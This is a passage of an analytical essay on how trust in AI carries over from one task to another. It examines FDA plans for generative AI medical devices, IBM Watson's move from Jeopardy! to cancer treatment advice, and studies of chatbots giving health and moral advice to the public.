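In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that its discussion paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarizes the main ideas. The FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. It would evaluate the finished product for its intended use, first on standard sets of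 test questions and then in conditions closer to real care, such as running the device alongside doctors without affecting their decisions.

The FDA modelled this partly on how doctors qualify. A medical exam can cover only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but it works because someone who answers the sample well usually knows much of the rest. A model's strengths can be quite different from a person's, as Kelly and colleagues found with questions that people find easy. Examiners would need to learn which results predict one another in models before they could rely on a similarly small sample. The tests in realistic conditions should catch some of what the exam misses.

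Testing everything would be expensive. If an assistant handled 500 kinds of medical question and each needed 300 test cases, experts would have to mark 150,000 answers, perhaps again for each new version. Many medical products also depend on another company's model, and a maker can't include updates it doesn't know about in its change control plan. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked how makers should detect changes to such models that could affect safety.

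The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. Monitoring works best when mistakes show up quickly, and mistakes in advice on preventing disease often don't. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but wants tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device to stay outside the framework. If the FDA agrees, the new approach will not cover the traveller's assistant.

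### Halo effects, missing trials and money

Validation drift is a halo effect only if someone thinks better of an untested use because of success in another. A doctor who has seen gabapentin stop seizures and then expects it to steady a patient's moods might be an example. But a doctor who has run out of approved treatments may rely on gabapentin without much trust in it, and the prescription would look the same in Radley's data.

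Trazodone is harder to explain as a halo effect. Doctors often prescribe this old antidepressant off-label for insomnia. It makes people drowsy, so doctors had direct evidence for the new use, though much weaker evidence than a good trial would provide. Any firm can now sell cheap copies, so a company that paid for a large trial would share the benefit with its competitors.

Off-label sales can remove a company's reason to run a trial, even when that company would get the whole benefit. Suppose FDA approval of a new use would earn the company $90 million in profit. A trial costs $20 million and has a 50% chance of success. If the trial fails, doctors stop prescribing the drug for that use.

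| Off-label profit without a trial | Expected profit with a trial | Gain from running the trial |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
| $60 million | $25 million | −$35 million |

Running the trial makes financial sense for the company in the first row but not for the one in the second, which already earns most of the money and would lose those sales if the result were bad. This is true whether or not either company believes the drug works for the new use. The second company also doesn't have to advertise that use illegally if doctors have started prescribing the drug for it on their own.

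Under 510(k), the law bases a new device's clearance on its resemblance to an earlier one, the predicate. A reviewer may privately doubt the new device and still have to clear it if it meets the standard. Makers respond to that standard. Tinglong Dai, who led a study of recalled AI devices, told MedTech Dive that clinical studies are not required for most of them, "and so people don't do it". His study found that about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization, and that devices with some clinical validation had fewer recalls, though makers who validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. The missing studies are easier to explain by cost than by admiration for the predicate.

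A halo effect is more likely among the people who buy and use these products. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI that analyses heart scans, points out that clearance certifies equivalence to a predicate, not clinical benefit. A doctor or patient who reads "FDA-cleared" as proof that a device has clinical benefit assumes it passed a test that clearance doesn't require. They transfer their trust in the agency to the device, and people who wrongly believe the FDA has approved every use of a drug are probably doing the same.

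An experiment could measure how much a halo effect contributes to off-label prescribing. Researchers would show doctors the same weak evidence for a new use of an invented drug. One group would also read that the drug had done outstandingly well in trials for an unrelated disease, and another that it had barely passed. If the first group were more willing to prescribe the drug for the new use, with price and side effects held constant, the difference would be a halo effect. A third group, told that they had no other treatment to offer, would show how the halo effect compares with the effect of unmet need.

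The company behind a general-purpose assistant faces much the same choice as the drug company. If users already ask about malaria tablets and pay for the assistant anyway, a good result in a careful test may bring in few new customers, while a bad one could drive some away or support a lawsuit. The company has more reason to test if hospitals or insurers refuse to pay for untested advice, because it can't earn anything from them until it does.

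## IBM Watson's move from a quiz show to cancer treatment

In January 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Four years later, IBM was selling hospitals Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended treatments for cancer patients. Success at one task seems to have won the system trust at a very different one, though hospitals also had other reasons to buy the product.

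### What it took to win the quiz

Most *Jeopardy!* clues ask for a single fact. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the example "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia". Watson searched a store of encyclopedias, news reports and literary works for several hundred possible answers to each clue, then used quick checks to cut them to about 100. More than 50 scoring programs compared the remaining answers with the evidence. For this clue, a check on dates ruled out Thoreau, born in 1817, in favour of Cervantes. Watson then estimated how likely its best answer was to be right, and pressed the buzzer only if the estimate was high enough.

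By 2010, Watson could answer the 70% of clues for which it had the highest confidence scores and get about 85% of them right. If it had answered every clue, it would have got about 70% right, which implies that it would have got only about a third of the skipped clues right. This matters for cancer treatment because doctors can't skip the patients whose treatment is hardest to choose.

The researchers also tested how far this skill carried over to questions from TREC, a research competition. These were worded more simply than quiz clues, but the software got only 51% of them right at first. After the team adapted it to TREC, it got 67%, close to its quiz result. Watson therefore needed extra work even for another set of factual questions, and IBM's researchers published this before any hospital bought the product.

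Choosing a cancer treatment is very different from answering a quiz clue, which has one right answer that someone has usually written down. Two good oncologists may treat the same patient differently. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues at IBM later acknowledged in *WatsonPaths* (2017) that some important applications don't involve quiz-like questions.

### From trivia to diagnosis

IBM wanted a challenge that would attract as much attention as its chess computer, Deep Blue, and also be relevant to its business, including health care. Major clients were in the audience when Watson won, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project.

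Some people quickly drew conclusions about Watson's use in medicine from its quiz performance. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) said that diagnosis "isn't really that much different from answering a trivia question". It also noted that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to bet on an answer in the quiz, but would leave a one-in-five chance of a wrong diagnosis. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* describes a Cleveland Clinic physician who was rooting for Watson and wondered what it might do in medicine.

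Watson's developers were more cautious. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) presented the system's use in health care as a vision and described the steps needed to adapt it. In February 2013, IBM announced Watson's first commercial use, according to A Medley of Potpourri (2019). The system would help review whether planned care was appropriate (utilization management) for lung cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

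### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, had begun a larger project with IBM in 2012 to build an "Oncology Expert Advisor" that would help doctors choose treatments. The hospital paid IBM $39.2 million and the consulting firm PwC $21.2 million for a business plan, according to a *Forbes* report quoted by Best Practice AI. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) puts the total cost at $62.1 million. The team worked first on one type of leukaemia, then another, then lung cancer. It never ran the pilots it had planned at two other hospitals.

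Lynda Chin, who led the project, described its difficulties to the medical news site STAT for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to process the acronyms, errors and shorthand in medical records, which busy doctors write less carefully than quiz writers write clues. Watson's skill with language depended a good deal on the kind of text, although it had looked general on television.

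In February 2017 the University of Texas System released an audit of the project. The audit found that the project had bypassed the hospital's IT approval process and that most of the contracts had not gone through competitive bidding. Fees were consistently just below the amount that would have required board approval, according to DOTmed, and the hospital had spent $11.59 million in gifts that it had not yet received from donors.

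The audit was mainly about purchasing, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice. IBM made this point in its defence and said the audit had reported 90% accuracy in lung cancer decisions. But *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the audit's finding that the IBM agreement described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". The agreement barred doctors from treating patients with it except to test it. IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016, before the audit came out. By then the hospital had moved to a new records system, and nobody had updated Watson to work with it.

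### Whose advice the hospitals bought

Watson for Oncology was a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering. It rated treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended. STAT found that these ratings came from a couple of dozen doctors at the New York hospital, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. Watson searched the medical literature for supporting articles, but these did not determine its recommendations. If this account is right, the abilities that won the quiz show had little to do with choosing treatments.

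STAT's reporters watched three of the doctors train Watson on bladder cancer. One question was what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence for any of the options, but they had to give the system an answer.

Watson could also cite unsuitable articles to support its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said it sometimes recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

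By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents, only two of them in the United States, had agreements to use the product. Some buyers misunderstood what they had bought. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson was like a "worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group thought its database showed which treatments had worked best around the world.

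### What agreement with doctors measures

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the treatment chosen by a hospital's doctors, often a tumour board of specialists who discuss each case together. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined seven studies with full results for 1,738 cases. The doctors' choice was one of Watson's recommended treatments in 55% of cases and one of its options for consideration in another 29%. The concordance rate is 84% or 55%, depending on whether the second group counts.

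Neither figure measures accuracy. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients, a program does so for 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right for 72 patients and may make the same mistake for up to 2 more, so concordance will be 72% to 74%. A program that copied the doctors would have 100% concordance but be right for only 80 patients.

Watson's advice came from doctors in New York, so its concordance with a hospital's doctors, meaning how often they agreed, depended on how similar their practices were to those in New York. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem et al., 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and found concordance rates from 23% to 96%. In one South Korean study, concordance for advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64% to 20% after insurance began to cover newer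 biological drugs, because doctors started using them while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy.

Some studies found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. In one study of stomach cancer, these patients survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But treatment was often less likely to match Watson's advice for older patients and those with advanced disease, who would probably have died sooner whatever their treatment.

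A better test comes from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) compared Watson's options with the treatments doctors had already chosen without seeing its advice. When the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was Watson's.

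| Result | Pairs of treatments |
|---|---|
| Same treatment, so the panel did not review it | 166 |
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' choice acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's choice acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel rejected Watson's choice in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%) and the doctors' choice in 47 (15%). It judged a treatment acceptable if it followed the hospital's own practices, which favoured the doctors. But the study included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which favoured Watson, and some of the researchers worked for IBM.

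An American study in Wu and colleagues' review measured reliance more directly. Doctors with little experience of breast cancer agreed with Watson in 62.5% of cases without its advice and 87.9% with it. Breast cancer specialists agreed in 80.8% of cases either way. This fits Lee and See's finding that people rely more on a machine when they have less confidence in their own skill. The less experienced doctors' reliance on Watson may have helped patients, since the specialists usually agreed with it.

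### Unsafe recommendations and the 2022 sale

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to the summary carried by KFF Health News. They attributed these errors largely to Watson's training, which had used a small number of invented patients and the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. In one example from Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), a patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that could cause fatal bleeding.

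IBM said Watson's recommendations were based on data from real patients and that 230 hospitals were using the system, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). This account and the claim that Watson was trained on hypothetical cases may both be partly true. At a training session on bladder cancer, doctors worked through hypothetical cases and planned to add real ones later.

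In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to a private equity firm, Francisco Partners. The sale alone doesn't show that the cancer advice was bad, because the business included many other products.

### Quiz, prestige and marketing

The evidence that people inferred Watson's medical skill from the quiz show is strongest for the first two years. *Popular Science* compared diagnosis to trivia, and the Cleveland physician's hopes for medicine came from watching Watson play. When MD Anderson began its project in 2012, Watson had almost no record in medicine. The hospital may have trusted IBM for its size and history, but the quiz show was by far the best-known evidence of what Watson could do.

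Later buyers gave STAT other reasons. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, thought AI would spread to every field of medicine and saw no reason to wait. S. P. Somashekhar, of Manipal Hospitals in India, valued the time it saved. For every case his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for, and Watson usually gave the same advice as the board in seconds. Both gave these reasons after the purchase, and they may have overlooked what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that buyers may have lacked the knowledge to tell marketing claims from clinical evidence, but concludes that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether this influenced particular hospitals.

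Memorial Sloan Kettering's name gave buyers a better reason to trust Watson than the quiz show did, because the hospital's doctors are experts in cancer. But buyers were still extending trust from doctors to software, and from patients in New York to patients elsewhere. Some of that trust was warranted, particularly in places such as Taiwan, where doctors follow the same guidelines as those in the US.

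IBM could also have sold the product without the quiz show. It ran advertisements with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan, and it had a strong reason to sell early because its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. But the advertisements promoted a name that *Jeopardy!* had made famous, so it is hard to separate the effect of the advertising from that of the show.

Medical performance explains Watson's fame poorly. Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of simpler programs that follow treatment guidelines step by step. Seven of the studies found concordance of 81% to 99%, higher than in many studies of Watson, but none of these programs became famous. They had neither IBM's marketing nor a quiz win, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The quiz probably helped Watson win its first medical partners, while prestige, marketing and a shortage of specialists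 probably did more to sell it afterwards.

### Who gave Watson authority, and what stopped it

In each hospital, doctors kept the formal right to choose the treatment. Watson's influence on their decisions varied a great deal.

| Hospital | Who brought Watson in | Its role | What limited or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD Anderson, Houston | Project leaders, mostly without board approval | Testing only | Delays, then the end of IBM's support |
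| Jupiter, Florida | The hospital | An extra opinion | Oncologists made the decisions |
| Gachon Gil, South Korea | The hospital | Displayed its advice to the patient and five doctors | Doctors and patients could disagree with it |
| Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen | Nobody, because the hospital decided not to buy it | None | Doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases |
| UB Songdo, Mongolia | The hospital | Advice that doctors followed almost every time | No cancer specialist on the staff to question it |

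At Gachon Gil, Watson's advice also changed who had authority among the doctors. Lee said junior doctors could use the survival rates on the screen to challenge their seniors, who would find it humiliating to keep arguing.

No regulator in the United States or South Korea required IBM to run a clinical trial before selling the product. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean researcher and investor, told STAT that a trial would be too risky for IBM because hospitals were already using Watson and a poor result would be very bad news. IBM had put its best-known name on the product, but the risk to a company's reputation protects buyers only if they can recognize bad advice.

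UB Songdo had good reason to rely on Watson, because its patients would otherwise have depended on generalists with little or no cancer training. But it had no oncologists, so it couldn't have repeated the test in Copenhagen, where the hospital compared Watson's advice with the judgment of its own oncologists.

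## General chatbots as sources of health advice

Watson for Oncology gave its advice to doctors, most of whom could overrule it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT advise patients directly, and patients usually can't check the answers. The best-known argument for trusting these chatbots is that language models pass medical exams. Passing them is better evidence than winning a quiz show, because the exams at least test medical knowledge. But advising a patient also takes skills that a written exam doesn't measure.

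### From exam questions to patients

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, beat the passing score on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam by over 20 points, according to *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams.

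A medical exam question includes every fact needed to answer it, whereas patients have to supply the facts themselves, often without knowing which ones matter. A traveller who asks about malaria tablets may mention a blood-pressure drug but not a recent bout of depression, even though the depression rules out one of the common tablets. A doctor would ask about this, having learned to do so over years of seeing patients under supervision. Passing a written exam is therefore stronger evidence that a doctor can advise patients than that a model without such training can.

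Newer benchmarks test something closer to giving advice. HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with doctors, scores a model's written answers on criteria such as safety, clarity and whether they refer people to a doctor when needed. In June 2026, OpenAI said the free default version of ChatGPT did about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

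Results on another benchmark, NOHARM, are more worrying. It covers 100 clinical cases, and 29 doctors developed the standard for judging the answers. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that 8.9% of answers from the best model, GPT-5.5, could have caused severe harm, compared with 24.5% from the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. These are rates of potential harm, and some patients would have seen a doctor before acting on a bad answer. Whether 8.9% is too high also depends on how often doctors' advice on the same cases could cause severe harm.

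### How many people ask, and what OpenAI promises

In a poll by the health research organization KFF (2026) in early 2026, 32% of American adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a second KFF (2026) poll that May, 29% said they did so at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* puts the share who ever use chatbots for health at 34%. Worldwide, over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026).

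OpenAI has added a separate space to ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. It opened the space to a small group in January 2026, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced its release to American users in July. The company says that more than 260 doctors have given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times, and that the result is "support that people can trust". It also says that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a disclaimer that may help keep it outside US medical device rules. But in a Pew Research Center survey, a quarter of American adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, which is very close to diagnosis.

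### What people achieved with a model's help

Bean and colleagues tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about a health problem. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten invented scenarios, whose causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

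The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
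| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing the level of care. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

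The exchange broke down in two places. GPT-4o's success rate was 29 points lower when it talked to a participant than when it worked alone, and the success rate of participants' final answers was at least another 31 points lower. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

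Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two participants described a brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

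Excessive trust doesn't explain these results well. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so participants who had copied every suggestion would have scored about twice as well. The same scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them, since a model that lists many conditions has more chances to include a relevant one. The scores for level of care don't have this problem, but the models alone averaged only 56% on them.

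Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% that human candidates need to pass, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded. Under the correlation benchmark, exam scores would therefore justify little trust in what patients can achieve with a model. However, some topics had very few questions (only six for tinnitus), so noise in the scores could hide a real correlation. The study also tested only three models, too few to show whether one with a much better exam score would help people more.

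When another language model replaced the participants, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer who tested only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how well the chatbot helps real people.

The participants were not ill. The researchers collected the data in 2024, so newer models might do better. The control group had access to a good, free public website, and people without such a site might gain more from a chatbot.

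### Whether readers can tell good answers from bad

Shekar and colleagues asked people to judge single answers rather than conversations. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had an older model, GPT-3, answer them too. Four doctors rated the accuracy of the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low. In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

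| Readers' ratings | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| How well readers understood the answer (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers, and trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably between the three types of answer. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low resolution, since a large difference in accuracy changed it by only 0.2 points.

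The paper's title says that people "over trust" AI answers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An answer could count as low accuracy if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". Doctors also seem to have judged answers more harshly when they knew an AI had written them. Six other doctors, who didn't know the source of the answers, found no significant difference in accuracy between those from the AI and those from HealthTap. So readers who trusted both about equally may have been roughly right.

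The experiment doesn't suggest that AI's reputation made its answers more convincing, since readers in the main comparison didn't know which answers came from an AI. When the researchers told another 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help, the labels made little difference overall, but people trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them. A halo from clear writing is more plausible, because readers understood the AI answers better and may have taken this as a sign of good medical content, much as the traveller does after seeing a well-corrected essay. The researchers did not vary clarity separately, so this is a guess.

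### Systems that ask the questions

Some newer systems interview the patient, which could fix the first breakdown that Bean and colleagues found. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

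*SymptomAI* (2026) tests the same idea on a much larger scale, randomly assigning 13,917 users of Fitbit fitness trackers to five versions of an AI symptom checker. The researchers expected that at least one version that asked follow-up questions would identify the likely causes more accurately than one that let users lead the conversation. Because everyone used AI, the study can show which way of asking works best, but not whether people do better with a chatbot than with a search engine.

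Chatbots are tested separately on their advice about how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that understating urgency can be fatal, while overstating it mainly leads to unnecessary visits. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format also affects how many failures it finds. If so, the models' score of 56% when tested alone in the British study may partly reflect having to choose from five fixed options.

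### Feeling understood

Chatbots can also win trust through their manner. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* cites research in which people found ChatGPT more empathetic than medical professionals. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) proposes that people who feel an AI understands them conclude that it must also know the facts, and then rely on its advice. That conclusion would be a halo effect, because understanding someone's point of view is little evidence of factual knowledge.

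The researchers tested part of this with 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. In a task unrelated to health, participants answered six questions about which of two countries had more people, such as Spain or Poland. After each answer, an AI recommended the other country, and participants could switch. Half received a neutral message. The other half received a warmer one, which began "I can see why you may have chosen [country]" and called their judgment understandable.

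| | Neutral message | Warm message |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to a right one | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Switched from a right answer to a wrong one | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The warm message therefore increased both helpful and harmful reliance. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time, and because the AI always disagreed, its advice was right only 36% of the time. If both groups started out equally accurate, about 58% of final answers were right in each. Warmth made the AI more persuasive without improving people's decisions. The same warmth could have helped if the AI had usually been right.

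The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the experiment shows that the warm message caused more switching. It doesn't show that people switched because they felt understood. The warm message was also longer, more personal and more flattering, and any of these features could have persuaded them.

The evidence for the middle step is weaker still. Participants who thought the AI was more socially intelligent also thought it more reliable and gave its judgments more weight, but they rated all of this after the six questions. Someone who had already followed the advice may have rated the AI highly to justify doing so. Mizrak and colleagues acknowledge that these associations don't establish the proposed path. To test that path, researchers could ask about reliability before participants decide whether to switch, and keep the two messages equally long and flattering.

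If the effect extends to health, it could matter most for people who have had bad experiences with doctors. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a survey by the polling company Gallup and the health organization West Health. Of the respondents who had recently used AI for health information, 21% said they did so because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

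### When there is no doctor to ask

Relying on a chatbot for health advice can be sensible even for someone who doesn't trust it much. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice 70% of the time, a doctor does so 90% of the time, and a person's own guess is right 50% of the time. Someone who can't see a doctor is 20 percentage points more likely to be right if they follow the chatbot, even if they know exactly how often it is wrong. Asking the chatbot instead of an easily available doctor lowers the chance of getting sound advice by 20 points. Using the chatbot isn't by itself a sign of a halo effect in either case.

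Among Americans who used AI for health, 65% told KFF that speed was a major reason. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave that last reason. AI being as reliable as a provider was a major reason for 18% of all users. A halo effect is most likely in this group, though some of them may have had good experiences with AI's health answers in particular.

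Pew Research Center found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, so lack of access can't explain most of the use. But it is a common reason among the poorest users. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes under $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

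In the same survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days, but only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. At least 10% of recent users therefore skipped a visit because of advice they did not strongly trust, although they may all have trusted it somewhat, since 33% of users did.

People also seem to trust AI more on some subjects than on others, though they may still trust it too much on health. An earlier poll summarized in PcMED Project's *US Poll Results* found that over half of American adults trusted AI on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, but only about a third trusted it on health.

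Using AI for health advice doesn't necessarily correct excessive trust in it. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, which probably explains part of the gap. Bad answers can also go unnoticed because most minor illnesses clear up anyway.

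Checking a chatbot's health advice against other sources would help, but it may be uncommon. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that 30 of 63 chatbot users had followed a chatbot's health advice and only 12 had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so users seemed more cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice but less likely to verify it.

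Researchers could better separate necessity from a halo effect by observing whether chatbot users switch to a doctor when one becomes available. If the appointment is free, private and as quick as opening an app, people who used the chatbot only because they had no alternative should switch. Anyone who still chose the chatbot would probably trust its advice, and researchers could then ask whether that trust came from its health answers or from its success at something else.

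## AI advice on moral and political questions

Users can sometimes tell that health advice was bad because the patient gets worse, but they seldom get such evidence about moral advice. Suppose the user whose essay the assistant corrected asks it whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. Part of the answer is factual, such as how likely he is to fall if he stays at home. The rest depends on how much his safety should count against his independence, and no later event will show whether the assistant weighed the two correctly.

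An assistant's record on other subjects is some evidence of how well it will handle the factual part of a moral question. That record is much weaker evidence of how well it will weigh competing considerations, because there is no agreed set of right answers to test that against. Political questions have the same two parts, but the answers also bind people who never asked for the advice.

### Tasks that seem to have a right answer

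People seem to draw a similar distinction themselves. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. They ran laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that people think machines can be logical but lack emotion and intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks that people approach with feeling.

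This reluctance depends partly on how someone presents the task. When the researchers made a task seem more objective, people trusted algorithms with it more. A company might therefore get people to trust its assistant on the care-home question by calling the decision a risk assessment, without improving the advice.

In the same year, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published what looks like the opposite finding, which they called algorithm appreciation. They gave people numerical advice and told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The tasks included guessing someone's weight from a photograph and forecasting a song's place in the charts, but also predicting how attractive one person would find another.

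The last of these looks subjective, but like the others it has a right answer, because the researchers can ask the person. Logg's results therefore show that people will take an algorithm's advice about feelings, but not that they will take its advice about which things matter more.

People may also be less reluctant to accept AI advice when they have a finished answer to judge. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

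In surveys, people's trust in AI varies widely with its use. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half of whom were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI more in health care than in managing staff, so high stakes alone don't make people distrust it. In another survey, of 10,000 people in 20 countries, respondents feared AI more in occupations where its abilities seemed poorly matched to the work. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans thought AI should play a role in forecasting the weather, but about three-quarters thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

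Low trust in AI on moral questions, like low trust in AI with email and files, doesn't rule out trust transfer. A survey that measures trust once for each task can't show whether an AI's success at one task has raised trust in it for another.

### Distrusting the adviser and taking the advice

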